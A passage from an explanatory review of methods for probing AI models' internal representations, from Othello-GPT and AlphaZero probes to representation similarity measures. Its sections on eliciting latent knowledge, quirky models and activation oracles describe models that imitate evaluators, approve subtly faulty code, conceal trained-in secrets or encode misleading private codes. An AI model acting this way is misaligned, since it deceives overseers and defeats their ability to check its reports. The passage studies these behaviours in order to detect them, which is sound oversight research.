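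The researchers also drew the map that each model's routes implied. The map for the model trained on random routes had streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. As a control, they took routes from the true map and added random errors at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the true map, so the model was not just following a correct map with occasional random errors.

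Failing this compression test is worse than having redundant internal states. A network with separate internal states for heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads would still pass if both states led to the same predictions. The taxi models failed because they accepted different continuations after equivalent routes.

Even so, the compression score is a weak guide to how well a model handles detours. The model trained on random routes merged equivalent routes only half the time, but completed 97% of its routes when random turns replaced half of its choices. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained transformers on the same random routes for six passes through the data instead of one. A standard transformer scored 0.65 on compression, which suggests that part of the earlier failure came from too little training. With detours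 at 75% of turns, it completed 85% of its routes. A model trained to predict several turns jointly scored only 0.32 on compression but completed 87%. A model trained to predict its own next internal state had the highest compression score, 0.71, and completed 95%.

Incoherence isn't inevitable either. Vafa and colleagues tested two transformers that an earlier study had trained on games of Othello. The one trained on championship games scored 0% on compression, and the one trained on synthetic games scored 98%. When they replaced 10% of each model's moves with random legal ones, only 5% of the championship model's games were valid, compared with 97% of the synthetic model's. Championship games, like shortest routes, cover a narrow range of situations, so a model trained on either sees few unusual ones.

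### What a model falls back on

The follow-up paper *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested how models generalise when they learn something new. It gave each state of a known system a random label, 0 or 1, and briefly trained the model on a few examples. A model that organises its inputs by state should give the same answer for two sequences that end in the same state, and often different answers for sequences that end in different states.

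On the same test in Othello, a transformer that had already learned to predict legal moves scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict legal moves had therefore not taught the model to use the board as the basis for new tasks.

The models tended to group different boards together if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves. To predict the next move, a model may only need to know which moves are legal.

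They also trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force of gravity on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and one of them was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. To check the method, they repeated it with a reference model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search found Newton's law every time.

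*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this failure to how the transformer received its data. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated starting codes, so the model had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs, and their transformers learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted the model to the most recent positions, its internal states came to represent Newton's forces. A network can therefore predict an orbit by extending a curve or by calculating a force, and which method it learns depends partly on how much history it can see.

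### Tasks small enough to solve

An evaluator can ensure that the optimum is known by building the task around a small state machine. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) does this with a game in which a 0 or a 1 appears at every step. The agent chooses the digit about half the time, chance decides the rest, and the agent wins if the total number of 1s is even. An agent that remembers whether the count is odd or even can always win if it controls the last step and wins half the time otherwise, so the best possible win rate is 75%. Random play wins 50% of games, which is two-thirds of the best rate.

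Agents trained with one common method stayed at that random level even after five times the usual training, and a probe found almost no trace of the odd-or-even count in their internal states. Agents trained with a stronger method reached about 80% of the best possible score and learned the count only partly. Allchin then tested 103 other machines in which, as in this game, no input ever merges two states. The agent failed to learn the state on 86 of them, and usually scored poorly on those. It rarely scored well without learning the state, so in tasks like these a high score is fairly good evidence, though not proof, that an agent tracks the state.

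Mikulik and colleagues point out that simulation can also compare two agents when neither is optimal. A close match would show that the agents work alike, which is also what similarity scores between trained networks are meant to show. But both agents could be making the same mistakes. The evaluator would also need test sequences that cover most of what the agents might encounter, which is difficult in a complex task.

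An optimal agent can serve as the reference only if someone can compute it, and Kuo and colleagues note that this is intractable for all but the simplest tasks with hidden information. Even for the tiger task, they had to divide the range of possible beliefs into a grid. In general, an optimal agent needs a probability for every combination of facts it cannot observe, and 20 yes-or-no facts already have more than a million combinations. For a customer-service agent, the definition of Bayes-optimal also depends on the true odds of every request a customer might make, and nobody knows those odds.

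## Can a reference reveal knowledge that an agent does not state?

Even without an optimal agent to compare with, an evaluator can look for one fact at a time in an agent's internal states. The evaluator chooses a fact that a reference can supply, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, and trains a probe to read it. This usually takes four steps:

1. Run the agent on many inputs and record its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.
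2. Get a label for each input from the reference.
3. Fit the probe on some of the cases, so that it predicts the label from the activations alone.
4. Test the probe on the remaining cases.

The agent's weights stay fixed throughout, and the agent never sees the labels.

### Reading Stockfish's concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed AlphaZero, a chess program that had learned entirely by playing against itself. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, and they studied only the network. Many of their labels came from the function that Stockfish 8 uses to score a position before searching. This function has separate parts for features such as mobility, king safety and threats. They also programmed 116 simpler concepts.

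The positions came from human games, typically 100,000 for fitting each probe and 30,000 for testing it. Each probe was a weighted sum of the 16,384 activations in one layer, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. A probe this simple can't compute much about chess by itself. The researchers fitted a separate probe for every concept at each of the network's 20 layers and at many stages of training. They scored most probes by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

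Early in AlphaZero's training, the probes could barely predict Stockfish's overall score. Their accuracy began to rise substantially after 16,000 training steps and levelled off at about 128,000, with an r² above 0.75 by the tenth layer. The probes could predict many other concepts from about 32,000 steps, around the time AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was changing rapidly.

Probes detected different concepts best at different depths. Their accuracy at detecting whether the opponent threatened checkmate rose all the way through the network, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead without any search. For threats in general and for the balance of material, accuracy peaked in an early layer and then fell. The network may have used this information and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a weighted sum can't read. An evaluator who probed only the last layer would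 have missed this information.

Some probes failed everywhere. Few could predict how many pawns stood on squares of the same colour as a bishop, and many of the other failures also involved pawns. There are usually more pawns on the board than any other type of piece, so a probe that can use only a few activations may not capture all of them. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks a concept.

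The probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's overall score included 12 cases in which it rated the position better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore such a capture because its search will find it, but AlphaZero's network apparently takes the capture into account. So although the 12 predictions count as large errors against Stockfish's labels, some may have been better evaluations of the positions than the labels were.

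Labels also restrict the evaluator to concepts that people have already named. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts without labels, then taught each one to another AI agent to check that it could improve that agent's play or understanding. Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied chess puzzles based on the concepts, as a test of whether people could learn them too.

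### Did the probe learn the answer itself?

As a control, McGrath and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to the raw board position, to find out how much the network's own computation had added. As a second control, they replaced the labels with random numbers, to check that a probe couldn't fit arbitrary values.

Random numbers don't expose every shortcut. A probe trained to read parts of speech from a language model's activations could memorise each word's usual label, such as "verb" for "walk", without using anything the model had computed about the sentence. Hewitt and Liang designed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The evaluator gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so "walk" might always count as a preposition, then relabels the text and trains the same kind of probe on it. The random labels are unrelated to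 anything the language model learned, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them.

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A large probe that scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control task has a selectivity of 5 points. A simpler probe that scores 96% and 71% has a selectivity of 25 points and provides better evidence that the information was in the activations. Hewitt and Liang found that simple linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes with similar accuracy.

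One weakness of the control task is that it always gives a word the same label, whereas in real text a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best model for such a task only memorises each word's label. A probe can therefore do well on the control task without having relied on memory in the real one, so low selectivity doesn't show whether it memorised the real task.

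A good control has to match the shortcut the evaluator is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes still did better than this control.

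### Editing the board inside Othello-GPT

Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that the agent uses the information. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a network uses such information by changing the internal states of Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on lists of moves in Othello. In this game, players place discs and flip any opposing discs that they trap in a line. The training data contained only the names of squares, without the board or the rules.

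After training on 20 million randomly generated games, the network's first choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. For a second version, the training data excluded every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it can't simply have memorised games.

The reference is exact because a short program can replay the moves and work out what is on every square. The best linear probe mislabelled 20.4% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. A two-layer probe mislabelled only 1.7%, compared with more than 25% on an untrained network, so it was reading something that the trained network had learned.

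The best error rate for a second network, trained on championship games, was 9.4%, or about six wrong squares per board. That fits the earlier finding that this network often treated identical boards differently.

Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT uses its internal board by editing one square of that board partway through a game. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed, for example from white to black. The edit alters which moves are legal, so they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board.

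Over 1,000 such edits, the network's predictions averaged 0.12 errors per case, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it left out. Its predictions from before the edits averaged 2.68 errors when checked against the edited boards. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the edited board, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The network can't have seen those boards in training, so this is strong evidence that it uses its internal board to choose moves.

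Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then found that the linear probes had failed because their labels didn't match how Othello-GPT represents the board. The model represents each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. The same internal pattern means black on one turn and white on the next, so a linear probe for colour can't read it consistently. With the labels changed to "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe classified about 99.6% of squares correctly.

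Nanda and colleagues also found that late in the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. It may have a shortcut for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. Yet editing the internal board still changed its late-game moves as expected, so it seems to use both the shortcut and the board.

### Present, used and known

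To show that information is present in an agent's internal state, an evaluator needs a probe that beats suitable controls on new cases. Showing that the agent uses the information requires changing that state and getting the predicted change in behaviour.

McGrath and colleagues established only the first claim for AlphaZero, and they acknowledge that their probes might detect something that merely accompanies a concept. Testing whether the network uses a concept is harder in chess because concepts depend on each other. For example, a queen shielding its king from attack can't move out of danger without exposing the king to check. Editing the activations for only one concept may put the network in a state that no real position would produce.

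Saying that an agent knows something is a stronger claim, and there is no agreed test for it. It is reasonable to require that the agent can use the same information for different purposes, and that the information persists when something else determines what the agent says. Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board to predict legal moves, but in the tests described earlier, a transformer trained to do the same didn't rely on the board when it learned new tasks. To show that a language model knows the truth when it gives a false answer, an evaluator would want to find an internal state that tracks the truth in both honest and dishonest contexts. Editing that state should also change other decisions that depend on the fact.

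### When the agent knows more than the labeller

Probing needs correct labels, but evaluators would most like to use it where nobody can supply them. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety group, named this problem eliciting latent knowledge. Its *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes an imaginary AI that protects a diamond in a vault. People watch the vault through cameras, but the AI may know things the cameras don't show. They train a "reporter" to read the AI's internal states and say whether the diamond is safe.

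The labels come from people watching the cameras, so the reporter could learn to be either a direct translator, which reports what the AI has concluded about the diamond, or a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the cameras would believe. The table compares the two on three labelled cases and one new case.

| Case | Camera picture | Label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
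| Nobody enters | Diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A cleaner lifts the diamond and puts it back | Diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty stand | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| New case: a thief takes it and plays an old recording to the camera | Diamond | None | Stolen | Safe |

A million more cases with accurate cameras would fit both methods equally well. If the people labelled the last case, they would mark it "safe" and penalise the direct translator for its correct answer.

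Adding cameras would expose some thefts, but ARC objects that this may stop working once an AI can carry out sufficiently complex plans. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes another idea, based on pairs of situations that look the same on camera, one with the diamond and one without. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, so the training could reward reporters whose answers depend on whether the diamond is there, though those answers could still be false.

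Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved two theorems about agents trained on an evaluator's feedback. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if the agent considers it the most probable, so a misinformed agent can give an honest answer that is wrong.

In the first theorem, the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern the agent can learn, so every agent that performs as well as possible gives the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. In the second, the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method does not select between agents that perform equally well, it may produce one that imitates the evaluator.

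Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model trained on an engineer's verdicts about whether code is correct. Even if every verdict is right, the model may learn to predict the engineer's opinion and later approve code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The second theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't establish how often training would fail to produce an honest agent. Real training methods may be more likely to produce one kind of agent than another, and the theorem doesn't cover methods that examine the agent's internal states. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a different solution, which is to train a model on verdicts of varying quality, tell it how good the oversight is each time, and then ask it what an ideal evaluator would say. The model has to extrapolate, because none of the training verdicts come from an ideal evaluator.

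### Quirky models

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) studies how probes behave when an agent's answers are false, using models trained to make known mistakes. Training each of eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions gave 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly if the name Alice appears in the question and follows a faulty rule if the name is Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob's rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so the model accepts 23 + 45 = 68 for Alice and 23 + 45 = 78 for Bob.

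In the most demanding test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. During training, a probe could learn to read either the correct answer or the model's own answer, because the two are the same for Alice, but they differ for Bob.

The researchers measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. Probes trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53, and probes trained and tested on Alice's questions scored 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between them. This share varied widely by task, with 40% for science questions and 92% for judging whether a review was positive. It was uninformative for two tasks on which the models had trouble learning Bob's rule.

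Probes in the middle layers usually still matched the correct answers, while some in later layers switched to Bob's wrong ones. An evaluator without correct labels for Bob's questions couldn't have told which probes had switched. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the layer using only the probe's training data. They took the earliest layer where the probe did nearly as well on that data as it did at its best layer.

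Contrast-consistent search avoids labels by looking for an internal signal that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, but it didn't solve the problem. It recovered 54% of the gap when fitted to Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when fitted to all the questions, including Bob's. Looking for unusual internal states, without trying to recover the answer, worked better. Detectors fitted only to Alice's easy questions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average AUROC of up to 0.95.

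These results are encouraging, but the vault problem is harder. Alice's labels are enough to rule out Bob's rule because it gets many easy questions wrong. In the vault problem, the human simulator fits every label, so the labels can't rule it out.

### Asking a model about another model's activations

A probe is trained on labels for one question, whereas an activation oracle is a language model trained to answer any question about another model's activations. An evaluator can't treat its answers as correct, so it isn't an oracle in the testing sense, despite the name.

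Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle from a copy of the model it would examine and gave it that model's activations with a written question. They trained each oracle on about a million examples, with questions such as what instructions the model had received or which words came next. They then tested the oracles on models that concealed information.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained the secretive models to use a fact while refusing to reveal it. In one test, 20 models each gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internal states. In another, the models followed a coded instruction, which the oracle identified 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.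 But Cywiński and colleagues' most effective methods gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "The secret is", and let it continue, without reading its internal states. The oracle matched or beat the best methods of this kind on only two of the three types of secret.

A correct answer may also come from the reader's own knowledge instead of the other model's. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier methods of turning activations into words:

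- **No activations.** They gave an ordinary language model the original text instead. On a common set of factual questions, it averaged 64%, the same as the better of the two methods when both used Llama 3.1.
- **Facts that only the examined model knew.** They taught it about invented people with invented attributes. Both methods scored zero on all six kinds of question.
- **Facts that only the reader knew.** They taught the reader about the invented people and left the examined model ignorant. A faithful reader should now fail, but the better method in the first test scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the question.

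Some correct answers in the last test may have been lucky guesses, but none can have come from the examined model. The reader had reported its own beliefs as if they were the examined model's, a mistake much like the human simulator's.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with real foods, sports and countries assigned at random to invented people. Their oracles scored about 14% on openly available models and 35% on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The openly available models scored over 80% when asked directly, so the oracles missed most of the facts these models could give. However, the activations came from a prompt that contained only the person's name, and may not have held all six facts about that person.

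Activation oracles often give wrong answers without indicating uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five measures of confidence on the secret-word task, using 6,000 samples for each measure and oracle. Asking an oracle to state its confidence gave no useful signal. For free-text answers, the best-calibrated measure was how often 20 sampled answers agreed.

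Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, show that relying on agreement can leave most questions unanswered. Their oracle named the secret word correctly 46.6% of the time. When they accepted a word only if at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% of the accepted answers were correct, but the oracle answered only 19.4% of the questions.

If an oracle answers "no" or doesn't answer, the information may still be present. Bauer and colleagues found that an earlier oracle answered "no" so readily that it scored 50% at detecting flattery, no better than guessing. Yet the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" separated flattery from other cases well, with an AUROC of 0.83. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

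A newer design, the natural language autoencoder, needs no labelled answers. One model describes an activation in words, and a second model reconstructs the activation from that description. The reward increases as the reconstruction gets closer to the original activation.

However, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a good match shows only that the description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. The two models could develop a private code in which "harbour" means that the examined model is about to refuse a request. The activation would be easy to rebuild, but a person reading the description would learn something false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim in a description separately.

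*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) changes the training reward instead. The usual reward can't distinguish two descriptions that fit different sets of activations if those sets have the same average. The new reward models the whole range of activations that fit a description. In tests on three families of models, it slowed the growth of invented details during training and kept the descriptions as useful as before.

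## How can the internal representations of two trained networks be compared?

A probe can find only the facts that an evaluator has thought to look for. An evaluator who trusts one network can instead use it as the reference and measure the overall similarity between its internal states and another network's. The usual method is to give both networks the same inputs, record the activations of one layer in each, and calculate a similarity score between the two sets of activations, which researchers call the layers' representations of the inputs.

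Comparing the activations of two networks unit by unit, the first unit of one with the first unit of the other and so on, fails because training starts from random weights and nothing fixes which unit will hold which information. One network may hold in a single unit what the other spreads over twenty, or hold it on a different scale.

Suppose that agent X has two units, and four inputs put them into these states:

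(1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 2), (0, −2).

Agent Y's states for the same inputs are the same four points rotated by 90 degrees:

(0, 1), (0, −1), (−2, 0), (2, 0).

X's first unit is active only for the first two inputs and Y's first unit only for the last two, so their correlation is zero. The second units don't correlate either. Y still contains all the information in X, because Y's second unit matches X's first exactly and Y's first unit matches X's second with the sign reversed.

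### What each measure treats as the same

A useful measure has to ignore a rotation like this one, but researchers disagree about what else it should ignore.

**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** comes from neuroscience and compares inputs instead of units. For each network, the evaluator calculates how much its states differ between each pair of inputs. The score is the correlation between the two networks' tables of differences. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) uses an ordinary correlation, while other studies correlate only the rankings of the differences.

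**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** finds a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's units that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. CCA ignores any difference that an invertible linear transformation can undo, such as stretching one feature but not the others. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that any measure that ignores all such differences can't distinguish between representations that have at least as many independent units as there are inputs. For a layer of 768 units, an evaluator therefore needs well over 768 inputs.

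**Procrustes distance** is stricter. It rotates or reflects one set of states to bring it as close as possible to the other, then measures the remaining distance. Evaluators usually scale both sets to the same overall size first.

**Centred kernel alignment (CKA)**, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, has become the most popular measure. Let X and Y be tables of activations with one row for each input and one column for each unit, centred so that every column averages zero. Linear CKA is

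CKA = ‖Y′X‖² / (‖X′X‖ × ‖Y′Y‖).

Here X′ is X with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each entry of Y′X measures how much one unit of Y varies with one unit of X, so the formula compares every unit of Y with every unit of X. The score runs from 0 to 1 and does not change when either representation is rotated or uniformly rescaled.

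In the example, X′X has 2 and 8 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √(4 + 64) = √68. Y′Y has the same norm. Y′X contains −8, 2 and two zeros, so its squared norm is 68, and CKA is 68/68 = 1.

If another agent has only X's second feature, its states are 0, 0, 2 and −2, so it can't tell the first two inputs apart. Its CKA with X is still 64/(√68 × 8), or about 0.97. That feature accounts for 80% of the variation in X's states, and CKA squares the variances, which gives large features even more weight. If the missing feature recorded whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, the agent would lack important knowledge despite its high score.

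The other measures do little better here:

| Measure | Score after rotation | Score after deleting the first feature |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, using the ranking of distances | 1 | 1 |
| CCA, average correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.97 |
| Procrustes distance (0 = identical, 2 = maximum) | 0 | 0.21 |

CKA can also make equivalent agents look different. One of the coin predictors described earlier counts heads and tails, and another counts heads and tosses. Each simulates the other perfectly, but their CKA is only 0.80 over the 16 states with zero to three heads and zero to three tails. An evaluator using only CKA would rate the agent that had lost a feature as closer to its reference than an agent that was missing nothing.

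A score also depends on the choice of inputs. If an evaluator compared X and the reduced agent on only the last two inputs, their CKA would be 1. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that whether similarities measured on one dataset hold on another depends mainly on what the models were trained to do, and less on their size or design.

### Testing the measures against behaviour

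Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed that a similarity measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't. They tested this on BERT, a language model from 2018, using deletions much like the one above. They deleted directions from the states of its last layer, starting with those in which the states varied least. After each deletion, they checked how well a probe could distinguish positive from negative text using the remaining states.

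They called a difference large if it exceeded the distance between two copies of BERT that differed only in their random starting weights. The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletions, and guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Share of directions deleted before the distance passed the threshold | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, weighted version | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
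| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CCA did best on this test but failed another. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two copies of BERT than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same copy. Probes find only small differences between copies and much larger ones between layers, so CCA was mostly measuring differences that mattered little.

Ding and colleagues then compared the scores with differences in accuracy across thousands of representations. For language models, the rank correlations were mostly between 0.75 and 0.9 (1 is a perfect match) when the representations came from different layers or had directions deleted. The correlations were far lower when the networks differed only in their random seeds and accuracy was measured on unfamiliar data. On a test of reasoning about numbers, the best measure had a correlation of 0.12. Two networks can therefore look about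 equally similar to a reference on ordinary inputs and still differ in how well they handle unusual ones.

Procrustes distance was the most consistent measure in that study, but it did poorly in a different test. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) trained ten image classifiers of the same design and tested whether each measure could match a layer in one classifier to the same layer in another. CKA was right 96% of the time and Procrustes distance 19%. With vision transformers, CKA's accuracy fell to 35%. A survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), describes tests in which no measure was consistently best.

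CKA is easy to manipulate as well. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) took an image classifier with 85.9% accuracy and trained it further to change the CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. They made all the layers look alike by CKA in one version, with 85.5% accuracy, and all look different in another, with 85.4%. They also made the table of scores form a picture of a Christmas tree, again with almost no loss of accuracy.

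To make the layers look alike, the training had moved some of the states for one class of images far from the rest. CKA gives distant points heavy weight, but the move may not affect a classifier if the states don't cross the boundary between two classes. In a separate experiment, Davari and colleagues moved all the states for one class in this way. CKA fell almost to zero, although a single linear classifier could still sort both the original and the altered states with over 90% accuracy. Moving the state for one image far enough also sharply reduced the score.

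Davari and colleagues don't reject CKA, and note that some of these changes may never arise in many applications. They recommend using several measures and being particularly cautious when the evaluator doesn't know how the model was trained.

### Joining half of one network to half of another

A similarity score doesn't test whether one network could use what the other holds. In the rotated example, CKA is 1, but X's next layer would give the wrong outputs if it received Y's states directly, because the features are in the wrong units. Model stitching adds a translator and tests the result:

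1. Take the early layers of one network, the sender, and the late layers of another, the receiver. Freeze the weights of both.
2. Connect them with a small trainable layer called the stitch, which is usually a linear transformation.
3. Train the stitch until the combined network does the task as well as it can.
4. Compare its accuracy with the receiver's own.

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) used this method to test what it called the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations. One prediction was that stitching a better network's early layers into a weaker network should improve the weaker one. Several studies have since stitched together networks that were trained differently on the same task, and the combined networks lost little accuracy.

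The stitch can perform part of the task itself. Balogh and Jelasity stitched together layers within the same network. Every layer should be most similar to itself, but stitching identified the right layer only 64% of the time in their standard image classifiers and 24% in the vision transformers. They traced this to stitches that produced states unlike any the receiver normally receives, but which happened to lead to the right answers. When they instead trained the stitch to reproduce the receiver's usual states, without reference to the task, the method always matched a layer to itself.

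Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that a successful stitch may prove little about how similar two networks' representations are. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale and another to recognise plain patches of ten colours, one for each digit class. They then stitched the colour network into the digit network, using only colour patches to train and test the stitch. The combined network was 100% accurate, compared with 99% for the digit network on its own task, although the colour network had never received a digit.

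Smith and colleagues also replaced the sender with random noise grouped into clusters, one for each class. When they stitched this noise into the later layers of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, accuracy again reached 100%, compared with the receiver's own accuracy of 76% on photographs. A linear stitch needs only well-separated clusters to score this well, because it can send each cluster to a state that the receiver already maps to the right label.

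These are extreme cases, because the stitch is normally trained on the receiver's own task. But Smith and colleagues found the same problem in normal use. When the digit's shape and the background colour each indicated the correct answer, they could stitch a network that relied on colour into one that relied on shape. Stitching in the opposite direction also raised accuracy at some layers, so we can't use the gain to judge which network has the better representation.

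A failed stitch is also hard to interpret. The networks may hold different information, or they may hold the same information in a form that the stitch could not translate or did not learn to translate during training.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* proposes a remedy that accounts for which input changes each network ignores. For example, changing a digit's shape affects a network that uses shape but not one that uses only colour. The paper also adapts CKA by calculating it on generated inputs that the sender represents in the same way as the original test images.

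### Translating without a dictionary

Stitching and the similarity scores need both networks' states for the same inputs, or at least labels to train on. In 2025, researchers showed that some representations are similar enough to translate between networks without shared inputs or labels. A text embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that represents the meaning of a passage. Two models' embeddings of the same passage usually look unrelated.

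Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a translator called vec2vec on a million embeddings from one model and a million from another. The two sets came from different texts, so there were no pairs to learn from. Training combined several requirements:

- A second network should be unable to tell translated embeddings from the target model's real ones.
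- Translating an embedding into the other model's form and back should return the original.
- Passages with similar embeddings before translation should still have similar embeddings afterwards.

To test the translator, Jha and colleagues translated a passage's embedding and looked for the closest of 8,192 real embeddings from the target model. For models built on different base networks, the closest one belonged to the right passage 82% to 100% of the time. Without translation, the matches were no better than chance. The translations also kept much of the meaning. For some pairs of models, a language-model judge found that text reconstructed from the translated embeddings revealed information about up to 80% of a set of company emails.

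This is stronger evidence of shared structure than a high similarity score, because the method could work only if the two models arranged passages similarly enough for the arrangements to be lined up. But all the models were trained to embed text, and the results were much weaker outside familiar material. Translations into CLIP, which was trained on both images and text, identified the right passage at most 35% of the time.

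Translated embeddings of medical records were also harder to match correctly. For translations from a model called Granite to one called GTE, the average similarity to the correct embedding was 0.87 on general questions and answers and 0.85 on medical records. Yet the share of correct matches fell from 95% to 8%, with the same number of candidates. Medical records probably resemble each other so closely that a roughly correct translation fits many of them. As with CKA, the average stayed high even though the details needed to tell two cases apart were lost.

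### Do capable models converge?

Jha and colleagues presented their result as support for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as models grow and learn a wider range of tasks, they converge on a shared statistical model of the reality behind their data. Photographs and written descriptions come from the same world, so even an image model and a language model should represent it in similar ways. If the hypothesis were true, similarity to other capable models would be some evidence that a model's representation was accurate.

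Huh and colleagues' best-known evidence comes from 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. For each pair, they found the ten nearest pictures according to an image model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, then counted how many pairs appeared on both lists. The overlap was greater for stronger language models.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with many more pictures. With 1,024 pairs, the average overlap between one image model and one language model was 13.5%, compared with about 1% by chance. With 15 million pairs, it was 0.8%. The comparison gets harder as the collection grows. In a small collection, the nearest match to a picture of a car may be the only other car, but in a large one, the image model may find a car photographed from the same angle while the language model finds a caption about the same make.

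When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the lists in proportion to the collection, always counting the nearest 1%, the overlap stayed stable, so the drop doesn't mean that the original agreement was an illusion. Under the strict test, the overlap also remained between 35% and 62% for pairs of language models and pairs of image models. Image and language models therefore seem to represent broad categories similarly but arrange the items within them differently.

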